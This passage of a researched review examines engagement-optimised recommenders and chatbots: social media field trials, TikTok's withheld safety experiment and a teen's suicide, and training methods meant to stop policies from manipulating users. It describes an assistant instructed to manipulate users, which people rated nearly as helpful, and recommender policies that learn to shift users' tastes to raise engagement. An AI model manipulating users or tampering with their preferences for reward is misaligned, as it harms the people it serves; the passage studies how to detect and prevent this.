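The points existed only in the assistant's instructions, and the trial involved no training on logs. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody lost money. But the trial tested real people, which Williams and colleagues did not, and it gives reason to doubt that ratings would expose this kind of manipulation. In the emotional scenarios, 86 per cent of participants found the second assistant helpful, compared with 87 per cent for the honest one. The gap was wider in the financial scenarios, at 87 and 98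 per cent, but training on such ratings would still have rewarded most of the manipulative conversations.

### What developers say about time spent

OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that the product worked. The company also announced reminders to take a break during long sessions. It tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign of usefulness, but dependent users would return too.

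Battelle (2026), in *Should AI Be Addictive?*, recounts that a Microsoft vice-president wrote in a leaked memo of making people "addicted" to Scout, a new AI assistant. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, answered that this was "absolutely a non goal". Neither statement shows what reward, if any, Microsoft used to train Scout. Meta is the most open of the three, since Nie and colleagues state that they optimise their social chatbots for engagement.

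Outsiders can test a chatbot's replies more easily than they can examine its reward. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) includes a test that uses a language model to look for "engagement hooks", such as cliffhangers, guilt about the user's absence, and invitations to return that have nothing to do with a task. The test makes an exception for users who have asked for a chatty companion. People interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) complained that chats always ended with more questions. Such questions may also be useful, though, and a model can learn to ask them without any reward for longer chats.

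*What you reward is what you learn* (2026) isolated the effect of the reward in an experiment with a talking robot in a public place. A program learned how fast and in how much detail the robot should speak. When users' ratings were the reward, it settled on a normal speed. When the reward was for conversations of at least two turns, it tended towards either slow, brief replies or fast, detailed ones. The program learned by trial and error from live conversations, but the result is relevant to any system trained on chats, because the style people rated best was not the style that kept them talking.

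Time spent with an assistant may affect people's social lives even when nobody has designed the assistant to be engaging. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most participants used the assistants mainly for productivity. The two-week group became slightly less lonely and spent more time with other people, partly because they asked people for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. The trial compared use with non-use, so it can't show whether a chatbot trained on a different reward would have had a different effect.

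## What field studies and company records show about harm to users

Researchers have been running trials like the ChatGPT one on social media for longer. Some of these trials changed only the feed and did not limit how much people used the app. Random assignment makes the trials the best public evidence on whether deployed recommenders harm users, because it rules out the explanation that unhappy people scroll more. Surveys and company documents cover groups that the trials leave out, including children, but they are weaker evidence of cause.

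### Paying people to put the phone down

The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song ran the experiment behind *Digital addiction* in 2020. About 2,000 US adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The team offered a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Using the apps less weakened the habit, so this group still spent 19 minutes a day less on them than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

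The team also gave a random group the option of setting daily limits that they mostly couldn't override on the spot. Without being paid to, 78 per cent set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which someone happy with how much they scroll would have little reason to do.

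The team estimated from these results that people would use the apps for an average of 48 minutes a day less if they had no self-control problems. This is more than the 22 minutes because overuse today also strengthens the habit of using the apps later. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent, which means the second group accounted for over a quarter of all the excess use.

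People can lose control of their time without becoming unhappy. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a typical participant from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Most of the gain came from better concentration, and happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. In their 2026 policy brief, also called *Digital addiction*, the economists put the cost of overuse in the US at about $20 billion a year. They also cite estimates that individual platforms bring their US users benefits worth between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year, so people can value a platform even if they use it more than they would like.

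The experiment is an imperfect guide to today's feeds. It left out TikTok, took place early in the pandemic and included no one under 18. The surveys also walked people through setting limits, which probably made the limits more effective. Most importantly for the question of learned policies, the experiment did not vary the recommendations, so messages from friends, notifications and boredom could all have contributed to the 48 minutes.

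### Switching off the ranked feed

For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feeds to chronological ones during the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms, so ranking keeps people there longer. Their political polarisation and knowledge did not change significantly over three months. The chronological feed was not clearly healthier, since people saw less uncivil content on Facebook but more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms.

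A later experiment suggests that studies which switch off a ranked feed can miss some of the effects it had when first switched on. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active US users of X to a ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised an index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance, and had no comparable effect on opinions.

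Gauthier and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the difference. The ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following those activists after they left the feed. These results are good evidence that a deployed feed can change what people think and whom they choose to hear from. They aren't evidence of user tampering, because nobody tested whether X's system gained engagement by changing opinions. A move to the right is also not a harm in itself, and neither switch had a significant effect on well-being.

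All studies that remove a feature or platform for a few weeks share this problem. If years of ranked feeds have given someone a habit or a taste, two weeks without them may not undo it, so a finding of "no effect" is less reassuring than it appears.

### Short video without personalisation

The most direct evidence on problematic use comes from a two-week field experiment on TikTok, reported in *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025). Some of the 612 users, all in the EU, turned off personalisation, and their problematic use fell significantly. Turning it off had no measurable effect on mental health or on hostility between political camps.

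This result links a deployed recommender to problematic use, not just time spent. But participants knew which feed they had, and the act of switching off personalisation for a study may itself make people feel more in control. It is also unclear whether the personalised feed exploited a weakness in users or was harder to leave because it was better.

*For you vs. for everyone* (2025) followed 88 TikTok users through a week with their normal feed and then a week with a less personalised one. In the second week they opened the app less often, spent less time on it and felt more in control, but they also enjoyed it less. The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from the novelty of the feed or from taking part in a study.

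*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes a four-week experiment on Douyin. The researchers paid some participants to switch off personalisation and others to stop using the app. After the four weeks, the first group used Douyin significantly less than the control group, reported working or studying more efficiently, and thought worse of the app. The group that had stopped using Douyin showed no significant change in later use. Perhaps four weeks of unpersonalised videos put people off the app, while those who abstained came back still liking it. The abstainers' mental health was also worse, which suggests that using an app less does not always improve mental health.

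Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making*, ran a 14-day experiment with Chinese undergraduates who spent at least an hour a day on short-video apps. The control group kept using the apps as usual. The others avoided recommendation pages and instead searched directly and used feeds of friends and accounts they followed. The number of content categories this second group reported seeing rose from roughly eight or nine of 24 in the previous week to about 12. A week after they returned to personalised feeds, it was back to about nine.

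Participants' sense of making their own choices fell from 3.65 to 3.28 on a five-point scale after one week, then rose to 3.92 after two. If the experiment had ended after one week, the results would have suggested that personalised feeds make people feel freer. Anxiety about choosing what to watch averaged 3.8 out of 5 in the first week and 2.1 in the second.

Zhu and Wang caution that their experiment does not isolate the algorithm, because personalised feeds come with autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications. They told students to turn off autoplay on sites such as YouTube as well as to avoid the recommendations. The analysis covers only 200 students, after the team excluded 32 who withdrew or did not comply. If the students who found the change most frustrating left, the results are too favourable. The study did not measure problematic use or sleep, so it is evidence, at most, for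 a wider range of videos and a greater sense of choice.

### What the ranking picks and what people want

Trials that change a feed show what people do with it, but not whether they wanted the posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked users directly in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, 806 US Twitter users let a browser extension collect the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Each person then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order. At the time, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting several kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering on a tweet for two minutes.

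| Measure | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

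Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the site. Yet participants liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. For politics, then, the ranked feed drew attention that people would rather have given to something else, much as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of the impulsive and reflective selves. The same conclusion would be wrong for the ranked feed as a whole, which people slightly preferred to the chronological one and which made them a little happier.

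Milli and colleagues also ranked the tweets shown to each person by how much that person said they wanted to see them. The resulting feed was less angry and less hostile, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Asking people what they want therefore reduces hostility in the feed but may limit their exposure to opposing views. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users in general, and the ratings captured immediate reactions to single tweets, reactions that may fade within minutes.

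Users have little power to correct a feed that gets their preferences wrong. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) explain in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* that TikTok's recommender starts from implicit signals such as watch time instead of asking new users whom they want to follow. Northeastern University (2026) reports that the effect of pressing TikTok's "Not interested" button can be short-lived. If a viewer presses the button but lingers on the next similar clip, the behaviour log contains two conflicting signals, and a reward based on watch time counts only the second.

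### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

Of these studies, the field experiment on late-night reminder videos comes closest to testing what happens when a recommender learns from people's responses. For a week in 2022, a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users gave a small ranking boost to videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. The boost applied between 1 and 5 a.m. to a random tenth of users, and stopped for each user once a reminder appeared in their feed.

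*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* reports that late-night use among these users rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent, and that engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign. According to the researchers, the campaign was meant to reduce use but revealed an interest in celebrities that the recommender had underrated, so the recommender began showing these users more celebrity videos, which kept them in the app.

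The platform randomised the boost but not the recommender's learning, so the researchers had to infer the recommender's role from how the feeds changed. A system that only updates its estimates of people's tastes, without planning ahead, could produce the same result. The researchers measured use but did not measure sleep. More viewing between 1 and 5 a.m. probably made some people sleep less, although night workers are awake then anyway. Viewers may also have enjoyed the new videos more than the old ones.

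### Surveys and usage records

Claims about how many people use social media problematically usually come from surveys, and the estimates depend heavily on the threshold researchers set. The international survey that classed 11 per cent of adolescents as problematic users required several symptoms. In the surveys for *Digital addiction*, 84 per cent of the adults often or always had at least one sign of moderate phone addiction and 41 per cent had at least one sign of severe addiction, but only 19 per cent thought their phone made their life worse. Contented people also show many of the moderate signs, such as checking their phone on waking.

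Linking problematic use to algorithms is harder still. Li, Yu and Tian (2026), in *Algorithm-associated digital addiction among older adults*, surveyed 367 Chinese people aged 60 and over and classed 77 per cent of them as at least moderately addicted. Those who said they responded more to incentives such as likes, discounts, daily tasks and personalised recommendations had higher addiction scores. Together with age, living arrangements and hours of use, these responses accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in the scores.

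A figure that high is suspicious. The algorithm scale includes items on whether likes and comments prompt the person to use the app repeatedly and whether they keep browsing in anticipation of the next video. Someone who struggles to stop scrolling would agree with both, whatever the algorithm was doing, so the two scales partly measure the same thing. The survey also recorded what people noticed about their apps rather than what the apps showed them. It recruited people who were easy to reach and already used digital platforms, so 77 per cent is a poor estimate for older people in general.

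Even with better measurement, a one-off survey would struggle to show whether watching videos makes people feel worse. If lonely people watch more videos and also feel worse, a survey will find that heavy viewers feel worse, even if the videos have no effect or help slightly. The recommender also gives heavy users more of whatever they already watch, so their feeds will look unusual whether those feeds caused the heavy use or resulted from it.

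Usage records don't rely on people's memory of how long they watched. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) combines such records with survey answers from TikTok users. The researchers note that nobody yet knows how much of the possible harm comes from the amount of use and how much from what people see. If the amount causes the harm, the problem is rewarding a policy for minutes watched, but if the content causes it, a policy could harm people without making them watch for longer.

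### TikTok's internal records

Companies have much better data than outsiders, and leaks and lawsuits made some of it public in 2026. In March, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in designing their platforms. The case was the first of thousands about social media addiction to reach trial. The disclosures most relevant to recommender policies are about TikTok.

In December 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid showing people long runs of similar videos on subjects such as extreme dieting or sadness. It did not tell the public that it would withhold the change from a control group of about 15 million users, according to Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection* (2026). According to a sealed document obtained by Bloomberg and described in Stanciuc's *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows*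 (2026), the group made up a tenth of TikTok's US users, and its purpose was to measure engagement.

A 16-year-old boy joined the control group in January 2022 and died by suicide a month later. TikTok's reviewers found that he had watched 7,563 videos in his last two weeks, about 540 a day, and that 73 per cent of them had themes of sadness or personal struggle. They wrote that the protection had not taken effect for him "by design" (Reddick, 2026, *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*).

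These records can't establish that the feed caused his death, because a boy already in distress may well have lingered on sad videos, which would have led the recommender to show him more. They are much stronger evidence that TikTok was aware of the risk. The company had identified a pattern of recommendations that it thought might be harmful, built a remedy, and measured its effect on engagement.

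Withholding a new safety feature from some users can be justified, because a control group is the best way to find out whether the feature works. A feature that backfires, as the bedtime reminders did, might also do more harm if everyone received it at once. But the case for leaving someone in the control group becomes very weak once their log contains the pattern the feature was built to prevent. If TikTok assigned users at random, as companies normally do in such tests, it has an unusually good measurement of how the change affected viewing time and exposure to harmful content, which one boy's history can't provide.

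Unsealed papers in a New York lawsuit also describe secret "ghost" and "placebo" experiments on thousands of children and teenagers who tried to turn on a TikTok safety feature, according to The News International's *TikTok allegedly used 'Placebo' safety tools on teens in engagement experiments* (2026). TikTok allegedly denied them working protections to measure the effect on advertising revenue. If true, this would be worse than using an ordinary control group, because these users had asked for protection and had reason to think they were getting it. The claims come from a plaintiff's filing, which gives only one side of the case.

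TikTok has changed since the events of 2021 and 2022. When the US Justice Department settled a separate children's privacy case with the company in August 2026, it said TikTok had new ownership and management and stronger safeguards for younger users, according to Tubefilter. None of the disclosures describes how TikTok trained its recommender, so they are not evidence that offline reinforcement learning harmed anyone.

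### Does "addiction" fit?

Researchers disagree partly because they define addiction differently. Economists define it as a combination of habit, in which using something now increases demand for it later, and poor self-control, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song found both. Anderson and Wood, in their Instagram survey, treated habit as an alternative to addiction. Reaching for the phone without thinking could therefore count as evidence of addiction under the first approach and as evidence against it under the second.

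Clinicians want evidence of impairment as well. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, on the disagreement among researchers. Some think compulsive social media use has enough in common with other addictions, including loss of control and continued use despite harm, to justify a diagnosis. Others reply that the evidence of true dependency is weak, inconsistent and based on self-reports, and that many heavy users are not impaired unless they already had other problems.

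Nesi thinks "addiction" may be the right word for a small number of people who cannot stop despite serious damage to their lives, but the wrong one for the vast majority. Techdirt, an opinion site that opposes the verdicts, uses this view to argue that the verdicts rest on bad science. But Nesi argues that keeping the term narrow strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable, because it is easier to defend the claim that their products harm a small, identifiable group than the claim that every teenager is an addict.

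That also seems the best reading of the evidence on overuse. A small group lost more than 100 minutes a day to poor self-control, while many people lost very little. The first group may not have met any clinical standard, since someone can waste two hours a day and still hold down a job and sleep well.

It is more useful to judge a recommender by whether people would choose its features in advance. *Digital addiction* distinguishes features that make people want to allow themselves more use in future from those that make them want to restrict it. Both kinds raise minutes watched, but only the second works against the user. A platform could test which kind autoplay is by letting people choose, when they are not in the middle of a video, whether it will be on the next day. The paper calls for more research on the distinction.

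The dispute is also about cause, and the sceptics have a strong case against claims of large average harm. The economists cite a four-week break from Facebook that improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and a five-week break from Facebook or Instagram that improved a similar index by about 0.05. On Douyin, abstaining made mental health worse. Improvements this small are hard to reconcile with the claim that social media makes most adults miserable.

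These trials do not rule out serious harm to a minority, to children, or over several years. They also show little about what would happen if everybody used these apps less. A teenager who gives up an app alone may lose touch with friends who still use it, so a trial can make quitting look worse than it would be if the whole class quit together. In other research the economists cite, users valued a platform when asked about it in isolation, but were worse off once the researchers included the harm of being left out.

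### How to test the policy itself

The public experiments measure outcomes such as problematic use and well-being, but they replace or alter a whole feed. The tests at LinkedIn and Kuaishou changed only the policy, but their published results covered only how people used the service. None of these studies separates the effect of reinforcement learning on *harm* from the effects of ordinary ranking, autoplay, endless scrolling and notifications.

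Researchers who study app design have a similar gap to fill. Monge Roffarello and De Luca (2026) call for field studies that separate the effects of particular design patterns from those of friction and context. For a learned policy, such a study would need at least four random groups using the same app:

| Group | How the app orders videos | What the comparison with the row above would measure |
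|---|---|---|
| 1 | Newest first, from accounts the user follows | – |
| 2 | By predicted minutes watched of the next video | Ordinary personalised ranking |
| 3 | By a policy trained offline for minutes watched over the long run, then frozen | Planning ahead |
| 4 | By the same policy, retrained every week on this group's responses | Learning from its own effects |

Groups 2 and 3 would need the same log, catalogue and network size, so that they differed only in the discount factor and the training it requires. Each group's new data would have to stay separate. If group 2's ranker retrained on group 4's log, it could pick up some of what group 4's policy had learned, which would shrink the difference between them. Within every group, the researchers would also turn off autoplay and notifications for a random half of users, because a policy that plans ahead might be fairly harmless when playback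 stops after each video but much more harmful when the next one starts automatically.

Besides measuring time spent on the feed, the researchers would ask people about problematic use, sleep and whether they regretted the previous evening's viewing, and let them choose their feed for the following week. The study would have to last for months and keep following people after they all returned to the same feed, since the effects of X's ranked feed continued after people stopped using it. It would also need informed consent and a rule for moving anyone whose log showed signs of serious distress to a safer feed, a protection that TikTok's control group evidently lacked in at least one case.

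If people in group 3 watched more than those in group 2 but reported no more problematic use and kept choosing that feed, planning ahead would have improved the service. If people in group 3 watched for the same time as those in group 2 but slept worse or regretted more of their viewing, the policy would probably have kept them watching in a more harmful way. If groups 2 and 3 both did worse than group 1 by the same amount, the problem would be ranking by watch time, and banning reinforcement learning would achieve little.

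Detecting a rise in problematic use from 11 to 12 per cent would take about 16,000 survey responses in each of two groups, and detecting a half-point rise would take about 63,000 in each. Most academic studies are far smaller than that, but these samples would be small for Kuaishou, whose two-week test of AURO covered an average of 25 million active users a day.

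## Training methods meant to prevent manipulation

If a trial of that kind showed that a policy harmed people by planning ahead, the operator would have to train it differently. Pessimism would not be enough, because it penalises choices that are rare in the log, regardless of their effect on the user. Researchers have instead proposed penalties for changing users' tastes, training that ignores some of a policy's effects, shorter planning horizons, and rewards other than engagement.

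All of these methods are settings in the operator's own training code. An operator that wants to exploit its users can leave them out, so they cannot stop deliberate misuse. They might still protect the users of an operator that means no harm but has never checked how its policy affects people.

### Penalising changes in users' tastes

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, set out to predict how a new policy would change people's tastes before it reaches any real user. They start from an ordinary behaviour log of what the old system offered and what each user picked. A neural network takes a user's history and estimates their current tastes. An assumed *choice model* then turns those tastes into predicted picks:

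chance of picking an item ∝ its share of the selection × exp(β × its fit with the user's tastes)

where β sets how consistently people pick what they like. Suppose two items are equally common, and one fits the user's tastes perfectly (a fit of 1) while the other has a fit of 0. Users pick the first about 2.7 times as often as the second if β is 1, and 55 times as often if β is 4. Training adjusts the network until its predicted picks match the log. To try out a new policy, the team lets it make an offer to a simulated user, draws a pick, adds both to the history and repeats.

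This predicts a change in tastes but does not show whether the change is bad. Instead of defining good tastes, Carroll and colleagues name some changes that they are prepared to trust, which they call *safe shifts*. One is no change at all from the user's initial tastes. The other is whatever change would have happened if the recommender had shown items at random, as a rough substitute for having no recommender. The penalised policy maximises the sum of three scores for the user's picks:

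fit with current tastes + fit with initial tastes + fit with the tastes a random feed would have produced

Suppose a policy has turned a cooking fan into a fan of celebrity gossip. A gossip clip might score 0.9 by the user's current tastes, 0.1 by their initial tastes and 0.2 by the tastes a random feed would have produced, for a total of 1.2. If the policy had left the user's tastes alone, a cooking clip might have scored 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, for a total of 2.0. The penalised policy would therefore leave the user's tastes alone, while an ordinary policy would shift them towards gossip because it counts only the score by current tastes, and 0.9 is higher than 0.7.

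The team tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's tastes directly. The simulated users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with certain tastes also chose more consistently than others, so a policy could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

| Score | Short horizon, no penalty | Long horizon, no penalty | Short horizon, penalty | Long horizon, penalty |
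|---|---|---|---|---|
| By current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By tastes after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined, as published | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, planning ahead raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49 but lowered the score based on users' initial tastes from 1.99 to −0.08. On average, users were picking things that would have had almost no value to them at the start. The penalty raised the long-horizon policy's combined score from 6.33 to 16.05. Some rise was to be expected because the penalised policy was trained to maximise that score, but the paper's plots also show users' tastes staying closer to both baselines.

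The penalty cut the long-horizon policy's engagement by 30 per cent, to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but a company that counts a 0.1 per cent gain as a success would consider it large. Keeping users who would otherwise leave might have offset some of the loss, but the simulation could not show this because its users had to choose an item every time, even from a feed they disliked.

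The policies in the table trained directly on the simulated users, which an operator could not safely do with real people. The team therefore also trained policies on the network's predictions alone. The combined score was then 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it, so the method still worked. But the network overestimated the unpenalised policy's scores. It put the combined score at 7.17, more than twice the true figure, and the score by random-feed tastes at 1.48, when the true figure was −1.83. An operator relying on the network would have ranked the two policies correctly but badly underestimated how poor the worse one was.

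The log was also unusually useful because it was varied and contained plenty of evidence about the random feed that served as a baseline. Half of it came from a recommender that chose among different selections at random, and the other half from one that showed an even mix 80 per cent of the time.

### What counts as a taste, and which changes are safe

The choice model is the method's weakest assumption. Carroll and colleagues explain that they need one because the log records people's picks but not their tastes, and different tastes can produce the same picks. Their estimates stayed fairly accurate when they gave the network a somewhat wrong value of β, but got worse with larger errors. An operator can detect some of these errors, because a bad choice model tends to predict picks less accurately.

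The method could not detect a choice model that predicts picks perfectly but infers the wrong preferences from them. The model assumes that people tend to pick what they like. If someone watches clips they find hard to stop watching but would rather avoid, the network will infer that they like those clips, and the penalty will then discourage changes to that supposed preference. The method is aimed at policies that change users and offers little protection against those that exploit an existing weakness.

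Someone also has to decide which changes are safe. Using initial tastes as the baseline penalises a policy for helping a beginner become keen on the guitar. Using the random feed as the baseline allows some change, but what the feed shows depends on the catalogue. If a third of an app's videos promote gambling, some growth in users' interest in gambling will count as natural. Carroll and colleagues' ideal baseline is how tastes would develop in someone who could see everything and choose freely. No such person exists, so they use the random feed instead. They acknowledge that any list of safe shifts will be incomplete, so the method will sometimes penalise harmless policies.

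Earlier policies may already have changed the tastes of people who have used a service for years. The team therefore trained one network to infer a user's initial tastes and another to estimate how those tastes would have developed under a different policy. The second network's estimates were generally somewhat less accurate than the team's other estimates.

An operator that adopted the whole method would probably avoid the worst kind of user tampering, but building it takes unusual care, which a careless operator is unlikely to take. An operator that wants to manipulate users might find the method useful, because its network predicts how each policy will change people's tastes. If the operator replaced the safe tastes in the objective with a sponsor's preferred tastes, training would reward the policy for steering users towards them.

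### Shorter horizons

A much simpler remedy is to set the discount factor to 0 or close to it, so that the policy doesn't plan ahead. A modest reduction may do nothing. In the worked example of settled and restless users, teasers were worth more whenever the discount factor was above about 0.29.

Short horizons helped in the simulation of Carroll and colleagues, but less than the penalty did. The short-horizon policy moved users' tastes in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but not as far. Adding the penalty raised the short-horizon policy's score, judged by users' initial tastes, to 3.61, still well below the penalised long-horizon policy's 6.21. Avoiding a harmful change can require giving up a good recommendation now, and a policy that ignores future reward is not trained to do that. Krueger and colleagues' experiments also showed that short-horizon learners can end up acting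 for later reward, because of how engineers select them or how the logging policy behaved.

Short horizons can also make a service worse, because they can favour clickbait that reduces use in the long run. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and collects public evidence on the subject. When YouTube lowered the ranking of tabloid-style videos, watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook did roughly the reverse, removing many of the quality measures from some users' ranking, with the largest effects on clickbait and pages full of adverts. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

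Training with a short horizon removes most of the reward for multi-step manipulation, such as showing partisans seven posts they dislike in order to polarise them. This helps if the operator is careless, but an operator who wants to manipulate users can restore the long horizon by changing one number. A short horizon also does nothing about content that keeps users wanting more, because it increases their time on the platform immediately.

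### Ignoring effects that pass through the user

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way for a policy to plan ahead without planning to change the user. The paper calls a part of the world *delicate* if a good reward for it is hard to write and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example, since few people would want an engineer to specify which beliefs deserve a higher score.

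Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues instead treat the person's position as delicate and score each action as if it could not affect that position. Pushing then gains the agent nothing, so it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, however, the agent takes the short path, because it still responds to where the person actually is.

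The general rule is

score of an action = expected reward, with the delicate state developing as it would have after a default action

A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects that reach the reward by causal paths that avoid the delicate state. The designer can set the default for the delicate state by simulating a trusted policy, assuming a usual pattern of change, or holding the state fixed.

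The rule works well for the settled user in the worked example. With restlessness held fixed, a teaser earns 6 minutes now and a calm item earns 10, and neither affects the minutes expected later, so the policy shows the calm item. But when a user opens the app already restless, the teaser earns 20 minutes and the calm item 12, so the policy shows teasers for as long as the user stays restless. The rule removes the incentive to calm users along with the incentive to make them restless.

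Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, so the recommender could still try to win loyal users. All three ways of setting the default slowed the change in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15 per cent more training time. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, moving learners between copies of the environment, slowed the change at first but led to more of it in the end.

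Interests still drifted under the new method, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is *stable*, meaning that influence without a purpose does it little harm. Proving stability is an unsolved problem. If the articles that best suit someone's present views also happen to radicalise them, a policy with no incentive to radicalise anyone will still show those articles.

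Applying the method to real people is harder still. Over more than one step, an operator can't measure the score directly by experiment, because nobody can show a person one feed while their interests develop as if they had seen another. The operator would need a simulated user, and to build one it would again have to learn tastes from a log. It would also have to list the delicate states. An operator that intended to manipulate users would leave the list empty, and a careless one might protect political beliefs but forget mood or sleep, leaving the policy free to exploit both.

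### Do remedies for reward tampering carry over?

These methods draw some of their ideas from research on *reward tampering*, in which a system interferes with its own reward, for example by corrupting its record of what its designers want. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most remedies for that problem do not fit recommenders. A recommender that polarises its users changes its environment, which includes those users, but not its reward function, since a click is still worth 1.

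The difference matters because several of the remedies assume *uninformativity*, which for a feed would mean that users' hidden interests have no effect on what the system records next. But those interests cause the clicks, and the recommender needs to record clicks to learn.

An operator could in principle train a model of each user's tastes, freeze it, and reward the policy for the engagement that the frozen model predicts. The policy would then gain no reward from changing the user's tastes. But the frozen model goes out of date. If someone becomes interested in politics on their own and clicks on the occasional political post, the model will still predict no interest, and the policy will continue to show such posts rarely. Updating the model requires some way to distinguish the changes people make themselves from those the recommender causes.

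Both alternatives partly answer this objection. Farquhar and colleagues treat the frozen model as one case of their method and also allow defaults in which tastes develop over time. The random feed used by Carroll and colleagues also lets tastes develop. Kasirzadeh and Evans credit Carroll and colleagues with progress but want a better understanding of how tastes change without a recommender.

Platforms may already have some of the missing data. According to Cunningham and colleagues, several keep groups of users on roughly chronological feeds for months or years. An operator could use such a group to estimate how users' interests develop on average without engagement ranking, but not how a particular person's would have developed. The group's members also see posts from friends who use the ordinary feed, so the recommender still has some influence on the baseline.

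### Discouraging long sessions

Livella and colleagues built their paired recommender around time, which is much easier to measure than taste. The engagement module earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it, while the restraining module discourages long sessions. Both give more weight to recent experience so they can adapt as the user changes.

The team let both modules learn from every interaction. They also found that slowing down the engagement module helped, because it gave the restraining module time to learn how to keep sessions short. The approach still worked when the team increased the number of content options from 4 to 16.

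Livella and colleagues conclude that the design reduces addiction-like behaviour without sacrificing engagement, but they give no effect sizes. They compared it with a recommender in which both modules sought engagement, so almost any restraint would have looked like an improvement. The simulated users have no friends and do not respond to what a video is about. Some remained "addicted" under difficult conditions, and the team's categories are not clinical. The modules also learn by trial and error without planning ahead, so an offline version for a policy with a long horizon would require new work.

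An operator could add a similar restraint to an ordinary reward by subtracting c minutes for every minute watched beyond a limit. If c is 1, the extra minutes add nothing to the reward, but the policy earns no more by helping the user stop. Setting c above 1 makes each extra minute reduce the reward, so the policy earns more by offering a good stopping point. The user could set the limit, as most participants in *Digital addiction* were willing to do. The limit would have to cover the whole day, because a policy that also controls notifications could otherwise split a 100-minute evening into two 50-minute sessions.

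This method may suit a careless operator better than the others because the log already records time spent and nobody has to model tastes or beliefs. Its effect would vary with the content, as Kleinberg and colleagues also say of enforced breaks and autoplay. An operator intent on exploiting its heaviest users would set c to zero.

### Asking users what they think

The methods so far mostly keep engagement as the reward and limit its side effects. Another approach is to ask people about what they have watched and include their answers in the reward. According to Cunningham and colleagues, five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items. Survey answers can differ from engagement. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that posts close to the limit of what Facebook allowed got more engagement even when people said afterwards that they disliked them.

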